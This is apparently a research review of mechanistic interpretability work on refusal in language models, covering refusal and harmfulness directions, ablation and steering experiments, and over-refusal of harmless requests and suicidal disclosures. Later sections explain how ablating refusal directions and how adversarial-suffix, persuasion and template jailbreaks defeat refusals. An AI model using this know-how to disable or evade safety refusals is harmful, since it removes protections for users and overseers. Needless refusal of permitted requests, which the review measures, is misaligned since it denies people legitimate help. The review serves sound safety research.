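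The choice of benchmark probably explains part of the pattern. All four non-safety sets and one of the safety sets come from a benchmark called CoCoNot, while the general harmful requests come from another, WildGuardMix. The CoCoNot safety set has cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with the non-safety sets, compared with only 0.13 to 0.31 for the general harmful requests. Because the harmless pool also comes from WildGuardMix, every CoCoNot direction includes whatever distinguishes CoCoNot's prompts from WildGuardMix's, such as length or phrasing, and this makes the CoCoNot directions more alike. The benchmark isn't the main influence, though, because the CoCoNot safety set is still closest to the other safety sets.

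Son and colleagues avoided this problem by using matched controls. Their cosines between knowledge and safety refusals are higher than almost all the cosines between groups here, but theirs come from the most favourable layer.

The XSTest direction is also less informative about over-refusal than its label suggests. The prompts on its "decline" side are XSTest's unsafe ones, which a model should refuse, so it is another safety direction. A more relevant check in the same study contrasted harmless prompts that Gemma refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual one, so over-refusals may work differently. But the usual direction contrasts harmful with harmless content as well as refusals with answers, while the over-refusal direction contrasts only refusals with answers. The cosine could therefore be low even if refusal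 itself works the same way in both cases.

### Subject matter or reason for refusing

A direction for hate speech might reflect the topic of the prompts rather than the reason for refusing them. To test this, the researchers had a language model sort the prompts into 18 subject areas without showing it their categories. The largest area, violence and weapons, made up only 12% of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 sets, and technology and health each appeared in 10.

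So the categories don't each have their own topic. Topic could still shape the directions, because one subject area may make up much of one set and hardly any of another.

A second experiment held the topic fixed and changed the reason for refusing. A language model rewrote the 32 prompts behind a direction so that each kept its subject but invited another kind of refusal. The researchers built a new direction from the rewritten prompts, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful requests, and counted how many refusals gave the intended reason:

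| Rewriting | Intended reason | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to missing capability | Capability | 6 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Safety to underspecified | Unclear request | 14 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Safety to unsupported medium | Capability | 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Underspecified to safety | Safety | 26 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Missing capability to safety | Safety | 26 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
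| Unsupported medium to safety | Safety | 26 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Only the change from 6 to 26 is large. The increases of four to seven refusals could be partly due to chance, and two rewritings had no visible effect. The study suggests that plainly harmful requests draw safety refusals regardless of phrasing, which would limit the effect of rewriting.

Its conclusion that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing is plausible but stronger than these results support, because the counts measure how refusals are worded under steering. Cosine similarities between the original and rebuilt directions would test the geometry more directly.

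### Steering and its ceiling

If the directions belong to different mechanisms, steering along them might have different effects. The researchers tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind and answered the other half.

Under strong steering, the 11 directions had almost the same effect. Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers added. Llama and Qwen mostly behaved the same way. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both refusal rates near 50% and so apparently did nothing. The researchers interpret these results to mean that all the directions adjust one shared control, with the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

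But a model that refuses nearly everything can't reveal differences in what the directions make it refuse. Weaker steering of Gemma produced clearer differences in the share of harmless prompts refused:

| Direction built from | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content policy (six sets) | 56–82% | 96–100% | 100% |
| XSTest | 65% | 96% | 98% |
| Missing capabilities (two sets) | 38% | 66–69% | 96–97% |
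| Underspecified requests (two sets) | 38–40% | 47–71% | 88–90% |

The researchers acknowledge that the results are nearly identical at high strength but differ at moderate strength. These differences don't refute the idea of a shared knob, because some directions may need more strength for the same effect. Oddly, the published numbers show Gemma refusing 20 to 29% of the harmless prompts at strength 10, well below the 50% it supposedly refused with no steering. Comparisons between directions at the same strength are therefore safer than comparisons with the unsteered model.

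Even at moderate strength, two directions might each make the model refuse half of the harmless prompts, but different halves, and the overall refusal rates would not show this difference. A better test would adjust the strengths until both directions caused the same number of refusals, then check whether the model refused the same prompts in both cases.

### What remains after ablation

The researchers also ablated a direction derived from safety prompts and tested each model on 47 prompts per set, all of which Gemma normally refused. After the ablation, Gemma refused 0 to 15% of the prompts in the safety and content-policy sets, but 34 to 45% in the four non-safety sets. Removing the safety direction stopped more than half of the non-safety refusals, so the direction contributes to them but doesn't account for all of them.

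Llama and Qwen still refused between 11% and 49% of the non-safety prompts after the ablation. However, the researchers had chosen the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour, so it is unclear how many of them the other two models would have refused without the ablation.

Some of the refusals that remained after ablation may be sensible replies to unanswerable requests, not refusals caused by a second mechanism. A text-only model asked to transcribe a recording can only invent a transcript or reply that it has none, even if nothing inside it promotes refusal. The automatic judge also counted some clarifying questions as refusals. When a user asked where to take a friend for dinner and the model asked what food the friend liked, the judge labelled this a refusal, while human annotators disagreed about it.

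Another experiment in the study is hard to reconcile with this one. It ablated each of the 11 directions in turn and tested the models on refused prompts pooled from every set. In Gemma, ablating the most effective direction stopped 14.1% of the refusals, and ablating any of the others stopped no more than 4%. Ablating the direction for general harmful requests stopped only 1.8%, so presumably it was ablating a different safety direction that suppressed nearly all safety refusals in the earlier experiment.

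If that is right, Gemma's category directions can cause refusals but aren't necessary for them. The angles between those directions may then reveal little about how Gemma's ordinary refusals arise. In Qwen, by contrast, ablating the XSTest direction stopped more than 70% of the model's refusals.

The study also argues for a common component because a direction built from all 11 sets together works broadly. It reports in its main results that this mixed direction stopped 69.5 to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. In the detailed results, however, those figures are for directions built in other ways, and the mixed direction averaged only 35 to 46%. That is still better than most of the single-category directions, but it is much weaker evidence for a common component.

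### Refusal style

The directions differ most clearly in the reasons they produce for refusing. When a model was asked for help stealing from an old lady, steering it with the direction for general harmful requests produced a reply that theft is illegal and immoral. Steering it with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced a reply that it was an AI and couldn't steal anything.

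Another language model sorted the refusals by the reason given. The test used 25 prompts per direction, all of which the model already refused without steering. In Gemma, steering with either of the two missing-capability directions made the model cite something it can't do in every refusal. Steering with the direction for incomplete requests made it describe the request as unclear in 76% of refusals. Each safety and content-policy direction mostly produced safety reasons.

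The pattern was weaker elsewhere. In Llama, safety was the most common reason given for refusals along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, and for three of the four non-safety directions, no single reason accounted for more than half of the refusals.

This fits with Son and colleagues' finding that knowledge and safety directions change the stated reason for a refusal, which a single yes-or-no signal couldn't do. The directions either carry information about the reason as well as making refusal more likely, or they change what later layers compute about the request.

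### Shared and category-specific features

To find out what the directions have in common, the researchers looked for SAE features that are active more often when the model refuses. For each feature $j$, they calculated a firing rate $f_j$, the share of prompts on which the feature has a value above zero, and took the difference between two groups:

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{should refuse, and did}) - f_j(\text{harmless, and answered})$$

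A feature that is active on 28 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered ones has a score of 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. The score doesn't depend on how large the feature's values are. It also doesn't distinguish features that respond to harmful content from features that promote refusal, because the two groups of prompts differ in both respects.

Each set's steering vector was the average of the decoder directions of its ten highest-scoring features. At the highest strength, these vectors made Gemma refuse 71 to 100% of harmful prompts and 65 to 100% of harmless ones, while vectors from randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. The Llama results fit the idea of a shared control for refusal less well. Llama's crime vector made it refuse 98% of the harmless prompts but only 59% of the harmful ones.

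The study then compared the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each set, out of 16,384 in the SAE. It reports that 878 to 893 features appear in all 11 lists, depending on the layer, while others are specific to one or a few sets. Those figures can't be right as they stand, since some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features, and every pair must share any feature that appears in all 11 lists.

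The pairwise counts are still far above the roughly 61 features that two random lists would share. At the middle layer, each pair of sets shared between 767 and 977 features, and each set had between 1 and 87 features that appeared in no other set.

Part of the overlap may come from the length of the lists, however. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, report about 91 active features per activation for an SAE of the same size from the same collection. A list of 1,000 therefore probably includes many features that are almost never active on these prompts. Those features would all score close to zero, and different lists could include the same ones for no meaningful reason. Shorter lists would give a better estimate of how much the refusals share.

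GPT-4 labelled the top features. Labels for those shared across categories included "harmful content requests" and "impossible knowledge requests", while labels for those specific to one category included instructions for crimes, transcription of audio, and exact predictions of the future. But the labels depended on which prompts GPT-4 saw. One feature appeared to detect requests with missing material on the combined data, malware and doxxing on the crime prompts, and attached media on the unsupported tasks. Shared and specific features are therefore hard to separate, because a single feature can be active for different reasons on different prompts.

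### Harmful content and questions about the model

Khindkar and Povarova looked more closely at two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, those triggered by harmful requests and those triggered by self-reference, such as questions about the model's system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer places before a conversation). For each kind, they fitted a linear classifier to separate its prompts from ordinary factual questions, using ten prompts per category, and took the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The cosine between the two directions was 0.252.

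This number is rather uncertain because, as Khindkar and Povarova point out, countless boundaries can perfectly separate two groups of ten prompts with 3,584 coordinates. It also depends on the method, since their harmful-content direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 with the difference of means for the same contrast.

Their ablation experiment gives better evidence that the two kinds differ. For each kind, they chose the 250 SAE features whose average values rose most compared with ordinary questions, and set them to zero at a middle layer:

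| | Harmful requests refused | Self-reference questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content features ablated | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features ablated | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random features changed nothing, and the model kept answering ordinary questions throughout. The separation looks clean, but each evaluation set had only 10 to 20 prompts, so one changed answer moves a rate by at least five points.

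The drop to 35% also overstates the change in what the model disclosed. A language-model judge sorted the replies to self-reference questions into formal refusals, deflections and others. Ablation cut formal refusals from 65% to 40% and raised deflections from 35% to 50%, so the model mostly shifted from refusing formally to avoiding the question in other words. On a compliance scale from 0 to 5, replies rose by an average of 0.20 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.55, which includes zero). Ablating the harmful-content features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 (interval 0.30 to 1.50). The experiment is therefore evidence of a separate effect on compliance with harmful requests, but for self-reference it is mainly evidence of an effect on wording.

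Khindkar and Povarova then changed the wording of the refusals by adding the difference-of-means direction for harmful content while the model answered ten self-reference questions. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 under random directions of the same size. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions, but its refusals now mentioned harm instead of its nature as a language model. The word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals. Gemma 2 2B showed a similar but smaller change.

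The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that the harmful-content direction carries information about both the category and the vocabulary of the refusal, while the self-reference direction mostly carries information about the category.

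### Circuit overlap across harm categories

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared the model components behind refusals, rather than directions or features. They covered five kinds of harm: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. For each kind, they calculated attribution scores for 126,976 MLP output channels in Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 20%, or 25,395 channels.

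They measured how much two such selections $A$ and $B$ have in common by their Jaccard overlap, the number of channels in both divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score is 0 if two selections share no channels and 1 if they are identical. Across the ten pairs of categories, it averaged 0.571 and ranged from 0.540 to 0.609. For selections of equal size, a score of 0.571 means they share about 73% of their channels.

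Two random selections of 20% of the channels would share 4% of all channels and together cover 36%, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11. The observed overlap is five times as high.

But that baseline is too low, because the selected channels cluster in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer. If all of them were in those seven layers, each selection would include 89% of the available channels, and two random selections would have an overlap of about 0.80. The actual selections are more spread out, so a fair baseline is probably between 0.11 and 0.80. Without random selections that have the same number of channels in each layer as the real ones, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.571 overlap reflects shared refusal mechanisms.

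The attribution method may also raise the overlap. Kasliwal and colleagues ran the same harmful prompt with a refusal opening and with a compliant one, and scored the channels by their effect on the next token. They took the openings from the same two lists for every category. Channels that help continue a stock apology would therefore score highly in all five categories, even if each kind of harm had its own detector.

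A training experiment gives some independent support for the idea that refusals of different kinds of request share machinery. Kasliwal and colleagues trained Llama to refuse crime prompts, changing only the weights of the selected channels. On a separate benchmark, refusals of health prompts rose from 50 to 90%, and refusals of prompts about hate and related topics rose from 76 to 95%. But training other channels can also strengthen refusal. Training the lowest-scoring channels instead raised refusals of crime prompts from 42 to 65%, while training the selected ones raised them to 84%.

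### Separate circuits, or separate detectors with one refuser

Refusals might differ by kind of request because each kind has its own circuit from the prompt to the refusal, or because separate detectors feed a shared refusal mechanism, as in the toy model of weapons and privacy requests.

Khindkar and Povarova tried to decide between them by repeating their ablations at an early, a middle and a late layer. The table gives the change on the compliance scale:

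| Features ablated | Replies measured | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Harmful requests | +0.05 | +0.85 | +0.75 |
| Self-reference | Self-reference questions | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Harmful content | Self-reference questions | not given | +0.05 | +0.65 |

The two kinds of refusal respond to ablation at different depths. This doesn't establish that they use separate circuits, as has been suggested, because two detectors at different depths could still feed the same refusal mechanism.

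The last row is more consistent with a shared refusal mechanism. Ablating the harmful-content features at the middle layer barely affected compliance with self-reference questions, but ablating them at the late layer made the model comply more with both these questions and harmful requests. The features' automatic labels also support a shared mechanism. The early features mostly concerned procedures and chemical reactions, while the late ones concerned apologies and safety warnings, which many kinds of refusal would need. However, the interval for the late-layer effect on self-reference questions, 0.05 to 1.35, barely excludes zero.

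A shared refusal mechanism would also explain why ablating one safety direction stopped more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals. But the model's wording reflects the reason for the refusal, so if the shared mechanism passed on only the refusal's strength, later layers would have to get the reason elsewhere. The best explanation probably combines the two accounts, with partly separate detectors, a common stage that most refusals use, and information about the reason passed along with the refusal signal. Refusals of different kinds of harmful request seem to share more of this machinery with each other than with replies about missing capabilities.

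### Refusals of people who disclose suicidal thoughts

Models sometimes refuse messages that don't ask for anything harmful. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested eight models on social-media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Depending on the dataset, Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, failed to engage with 21 to 28% of the posts, and Llama 3.1 8B failed to engage with 9.5 to 19%. These figures include both explicit refusals and replies that only referred the person elsewhere.

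Goel and colleagues tested whether these refusals have their own mechanism. They computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. They report that this direction helps predict which disclosures a model will refuse, and that ablating it reduces those refusals. They conclude that models may refuse disclosures through the same direction as harmful requests.

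These posts are an unusual kind of input, but they don't appear to produce a distinct kind of refusal. The common direction doesn't show how the models reach that refusal. They might misclassify a person's distress as a harmful request, or detect the distress separately and still produce the same refusal.

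## Recognising harm and refusing as separate steps

To tell whether a model refused because it misjudged a request, researchers need to measure its recognition of harm separately from its refusal. They can't do this with the usual refusal direction, because harm and refusal change together in the prompts used to compute it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two by reading activations at two different tokens and by studying the prompts that models get wrong.

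### Two tokens and four groups of prompts

Zhao and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They noticed that these models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the post-instruction tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at two positions where the model has already processed the whole request: the last token of the request and the last post-instruction token.

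They sorted prompts into four groups:

- Harmful and refused, from AdvBench (a collection of harmful instructions) and JailbreakBench.
- Harmless and answered, from Alpaca and XSTest.
- Harmful but answered, with many from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, including some that models often answer.
- Harmless but refused, from XSTest. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, and how to sever one's employment with a company.

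Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of each of the first two groups to get its centre, then checked which centre the misjudged prompts were closer to. Prompts grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request, but at the last post-instruction token they grouped by whether the model refused them. The team also tested neighbouring tokens and found none where the misjudged prompts grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

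Each prompt gets two scores, averaged over the model's $L$ layers:

$$s_{harm} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l_{inst},\, \mu^l_{harmful}) - \cos(h^l_{inst},\, \mu^l_{harmless})\right]$$

$$s_{refuse} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l_{post},\, \mu^l_{refused}) - \cos(h^l_{post},\, \mu^l_{answered})\right]$$

Here $h^l_{inst}$ and $h^l_{post}$ are the activations at the two tokens in layer $l$, and each $\mu$ is a centre at the same token and layer. A positive harm score means the prompt looks more like the harmful reference prompts than the harmless ones.

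The table shows the four combinations, with invented cosines for a single layer:

| Harm score | Refusal score | Predicted behaviour | Typical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | High: 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 | Refuses | Ordinary harmful request |
| High: 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10 | Low: 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | Answers despite the harm signal | Harmful request that gets through |
| Low: 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15 | High: 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 | Refuses without a harm signal (over-refusal) | Harmless request with an alarming word |
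| Low: 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25 | Low: 0.45 − 0.75 = −0.30 | Answers | Ordinary harmless request |

The refusal score alone predicts the behaviour in every row, and the harm score helps explain it. A harmful request that the model fails to recognise as harmful belongs in the bottom row with ordinary harmless requests. Some jailbreaks seem to put prompts in the second row instead.

In Llama 2, refused harmless prompts had clearly negative harm scores, and many answered harmful prompts had positive ones. Zhao and colleagues also used the sign of the harm score as a detector, with centres computed from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, which gives figures for all three models:

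| Share classified correctly | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| Harmful but answered | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

The evidence that models refuse harmless requests without a harm signal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they answer harmful requests despite one. In the two newer models, the harm score identified only slightly more than half of the harmful requests that the models answered.

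The grouping result for harmful but answered prompts is also weaker than it looks. The comparison at the last token of the request could include AdvBench and JailbreakBench requests that a model answered only when the post-instruction tokens were missing. Those tokens come after the request, so removing them leaves the activation at its last token the same as in ordinary use, when the model refuses these requests. These prompts would therefore group with refused harmful requests whatever that position encoded.

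### Steering and the inverted question

Zhao and colleagues compared a harmfulness direction with a refusal direction. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts at the last token of the request. The refusal direction is the difference between its mean activations on refused and answered prompts at the last post-instruction token.

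Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of them at its best layer, and the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1.

Since both directions cause refusals, refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which a judgement of harm and a tendency to refuse would lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request harmful should say "Certainly", which normally begins an agreement, while one that has only become more inclined to refuse should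 say "No".

They then steered the model along each direction and watched for changes in the answer. In Qwen2, the results were broadly as follows:

| Request | Steering | Answer without steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness | No | Moves to Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal | No | Mostly stays No |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal | No | Tends towards Certainly |
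| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness | Certainly | Moves to No |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal | Certainly | Stays Certainly |

The top row is the most informative. The harmfulness direction makes models refuse ordinary requests, but here it produces the opposite kind of word, so it can't simply be pushing the model toward refusal words. The second row is weaker evidence, because a direction that did nothing would also leave the answer at "No". The third row shows that the refusal direction does affect the choice of word. Results were similar for other wordings of the question, about wrongdoing and ethical standards, and for a version adapted for Llama 3.

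The comparison is not quite like for like, because Zhao and colleagues steered along the harmfulness direction only at the tokens before the question, but along the refusal direction at every input token. They used every token for the refusal direction because steering at the request tokens alone had almost no effect. This fits their account, in which the refusal direction affects the response but not how the model interprets the request.

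A commenter on the team's forum post about the paper pointed out that the "refusal rate" in this test is just the rate of "No" answers, and that a model that answers "No" has answered the question, not declined it. The commenter thought this might undermine the claim that the refusal direction mediates refusal. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, which seems mostly to be eliciting refusal words whose meaning depends on context. They left open whether models have any broader concept of declining. If the question didn't demand one of two words, they expected some steered replies to decline to answer and others to still amount to "No".

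Asking the model about harm may also prompt a judgement that it wouldn't otherwise make. The experiment shows that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement when somebody asks for one, but it doesn't show that such a judgement underlies every ordinary reply.

Harmfulness directions also vary more by kind of request than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the matching refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues repeated the inverted question on harmful requests from this category, subtracting the harmfulness directions of several categories in turn. Subtracting either the category's own direction or the one for adult content raised the rate of "No" answers to 100%, while subtracting the one for political campaigning gave only 32%.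 This supports the idea that partly separate detectors feed a common refusal stage.

### Recognition before and after safety training

If recognition and refusal are separate steps, researchers should be able to change one and leave the other mostly intact. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed.

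Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, also found that harmful prompts can still be told apart from harmless ones inside a model after its refusal direction is removed. The study tested 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, including base models (before fine-tuning), chat models, and chat models whose weights others had edited to remove the refusal direction. It measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The average AUROC across all 12 models was 0.982, and the edited models were within 0.003 of the originals.

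The base models also scored at least 0.97, so most of what the probes pick up must come from learning to predict text rather than from safety training. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined what safety training adds by comparing 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for harmfulness on the output of each attention and MLP layer. They also measured how much each output raised the model's preference for refusal words over compliance words, which they called refusal writing.

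Harmfulness was no easier to read after training, but in all 18 pairs the MLPs wrote refusal more selectively for harmful prompts. The median share of this writing that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. In another experiment, Weng and colleagues changed attention outputs early in the model, which shifted its preference for refusal words. Resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of the shift. This is evidence that recognising harm and refusing are distinct but connected steps.

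Weng and colleagues emphasise MLPs, while *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* traced most of the difference along the refusal direction to attention. These findings need not conflict, because the two papers measure different things. Attention in the middle of the network can write a signal along the refusal direction that does not yet favour any refusal words. That signal would count as refusal writing only once later layers converted it into refusal words.

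In six reasoning models, refusal came after recognition of harm. Probes could still detect harmfulness while the models generated their reasoning, but strong refusal writing appeared only at the start of the answer.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) tested more directly whether recognition can cause refusal on its own. In Qwen2.5 and Mistral, strengthening a recognition direction usually led to refusal. When the attention heads responsible for refusal were ablated, strengthening the direction did not increase refusals, even at very high strengths. So recognition apparently needs working refusal components to cause refusal.

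However, the two steps aren't completely separate. *HARC* (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions are closely coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that sets of directions for refusal, harm and instructions in Qwen3-1.7B carry some of the same information.

Over-refusal may also involve some harm recognition. Weng and colleagues compared harmless prompts that models refused with similar ones that they answered. The refused prompts had higher recognition scores in all three models examined, though on XSTest they still scored below plainly harmful prompts. This complicates the third row of the four-way table but doesn't contradict it, because the invented over-refusal there has a harm score of −0.15, which is on the harmless side of zero but above the ordinary harmless prompt's −0.25. An over-refused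 prompt may therefore trigger weak, mistaken harm recognition that a sensitive refusal stage acts on. Alternatively, the recognition score may partly measure refusal, because Weng and colleagues read it just before the answer begins.

Weng and colleagues' two scores carry different information. The team used them to decide whether a prompt needed an added reminder stressing safety, helpfulness or both. The average error rate was 30.3% with both scores, 35.0% with the refusal-writing score alone and 38.1% with the recognition score alone. The average covers successful jailbreaks, needless refusals of ordinary requests and over-refusals.

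### Does token position explain the separation?

Zhao and colleagues built both directions mainly from the same two kinds of prompt, harmful ones that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The directions therefore differ mainly in token position, and their low cosine similarity can't show by itself that one represents harm and the other refusal.

Llorente-Saguer's measurements show how much the choice of position can matter. Llorente-Saguer computed two directions from the same prompts, labels and layer, one using the last token of the chat template and the other using the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens. The directions were about 73° apart (a cosine of roughly 0.3), yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts well, even when applied to the activations used to compute the other. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a "protocol-specific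 direction", and that these measurements can't determine whether the two directions reflect one feature or two.

The main evidence for separate steps is therefore the misjudged prompts and the inverted question. Token position alone wouldn't explain why over-refused prompts look like harmless prompts at one token and like refused prompts at the next, or why steering along the two directions changes the answer differently.

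### Wording, topic and grammar

"Harmfulness" may be the wrong name for the earlier direction, even if the two directions have different functions. *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms*, a forum post, points out that researchers usually contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones on unrelated subjects. The direction may therefore partly reflect topic.

Punctuation can affect a direction too. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier using only the final character could tell them apart almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any directions. The risk is greatest for a direction read at the last token of the request, which could be the full stop. But only some of the harmful prompts that Zhao and colleagues published as examples end with a full stop, and punctuation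 wouldn't explain their steering results.

Phrasing is a more serious problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on final-layer activations to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions, with accuracy above 98%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, for instance by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The classifiers still labelled 63 to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. After GPT-4o rephrased them, the classifiers got 83 to 100% right. A simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases, not activations, scored 84 to 100% on the original task.

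Wang and colleagues conclude that such probes mostly learn surface patterns. This is a good reason to distrust a probe's label, but it doesn't show that the models have no representation of harm. The harmful and harmless training prompts were phrased differently, so the classifiers could use phrasing to tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues' harmless prompts are somewhat harder to distinguish from harmful ones, because they include XSTest questions with alarming words. Running their harm score on the bread-style prompts would be a better test.

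Probes also transfer unevenly between datasets. Wang and colleagues' classifiers recognised fewer than half of AdvBench's harmful prompts after training on other collections, and in some cases fewer than 2%. Llorente-Saguer's directions, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, transferred well to other collections, with average AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The different measures may explain part of the gap, since Wang and colleagues counted errors at a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank.

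Zhao and colleagues' detector had trouble with unfamiliar data. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 20 to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few examples, such as 50, from the category being tested raised this to 83 to 95%. These figures cover only harmful texts, so we can't tell from them whether false alarms rose too. They fit the finding that harmfulness directions vary by category, but they would also fit a detector that learns what each dataset looks like.

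A forum post goes further, arguing that the refusal direction tracks grammar rather than danger. In nine models, a direction was built from 15 pairs of phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course". The test used 20 sets of four sentences that varied in content (such as bombs or candles) and form (a command or a statement). Form had about eight times the effect of content, and in 77% of comparisons the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one. A second direction, built from pairs of harmful and harmless commands, also responded mainly to form.

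The post's warning about grammar is useful, but its conclusion doesn't follow. Its first direction, built from stock phrases and averaged over all tokens, differs from the one Arditi and colleagues ablated, and the post reports no steering or ablation. Its second direction came from principal component analysis, which finds the main axis along which data vary. This analysis normally subtracts the average first, but here the average is what the harmful–harmless differences have in common. If the author followed the usual procedure, this step removed the signal the analysis was meant to find. The forum's moderators rejected the post, citing its quality and rules against AI-written text.

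Llorente-Saguer's results answer the argument better. Directions trained on AdvBench and Alpaca separated JailbreakBench's harmful requests from Alpaca's instructions with an AUROC of 0.962, and from XSTest's harmless questions with an AUROC of 0.975. JailbreakBench and Alpaca both consist largely of commands, so grammar probably doesn't explain the first result. Alarming words alone wouldn't explain the second, because XSTest's questions contain them too, but a mixture of cues could still explain both results.

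### Policy and belief

The direction might also represent what a developer forbids. One forum commenter objected to the word "harm", arguing that refusals enforce company policy against users. Base models separate harmful from harmless prompts before any safety training, which is evidence against the direction representing only a policy learned in that training. Training may still change the direction. In Gemma 3, it rotated Llorente-Saguer's harm direction by 73°, and the base model's direction then worked less well in the chat model. A base model could also represent "forbidden" as easily as "harmful", because internet text contains plenty of information about what people prohibit.

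Zhao and colleagues call their two scores the model's beliefs about harmfulness and refusal. The scores only measure similarity to averages of chosen prompts, and one could compute a similar score for cookery or legal language without concluding that the model believes anything. The steering results justify a somewhat stronger claim, because changing the harmfulness direction alters both whether a model refuses and how it answers questions about harm. A belief should affect both tasks, but so should a representation of dangerous subject matter. Telling the two apart would require comparing requests on the same dangerous subject where only one answer would do harm, such as how to treat a poisoning and how to cause one.

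## What different jailbreak families do to each step

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a jailbreak can interfere with either, or leave both alone and control how the answer begins. Researchers have started to sort attacks this way by measuring the harm and refusal signals on successful jailbreak prompts. The results vary by jailbreak family and by model, and some are hard to interpret.

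### Adversarial suffixes

In an early analysis of adversarial suffixes, Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared one suffix that jailbroke the smallest Qwen model they studied with random text of the same length. The activations still extended far along the refusal direction when random text followed a harmful request, but not when the adversarial suffix did.

The team traced this to a few attention heads that normally write strongly along the refusal direction. On an ordinary harmful request, these heads attend mostly to the request. Adding the suffix shifted their attention to the suffix, and they wrote much less along the refusal direction. This explains how a string of gibberish can prevent a refusal without changing the request. The analysis covers only one suffix in one small model, though *HARC* cites a later study that also describes successful suffixes as hijacking attention.

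The team tracked only one direction, so they couldn't tell whether the model still recognised the harm. Zhao and colleagues later applied both their harm score and their refusal score to suffixes and two other kinds of jailbreak, persuasion and templates. Persuasion rewords the request as an appeal to the model, and templates insert it into a prewritten scenario, often with a persona.

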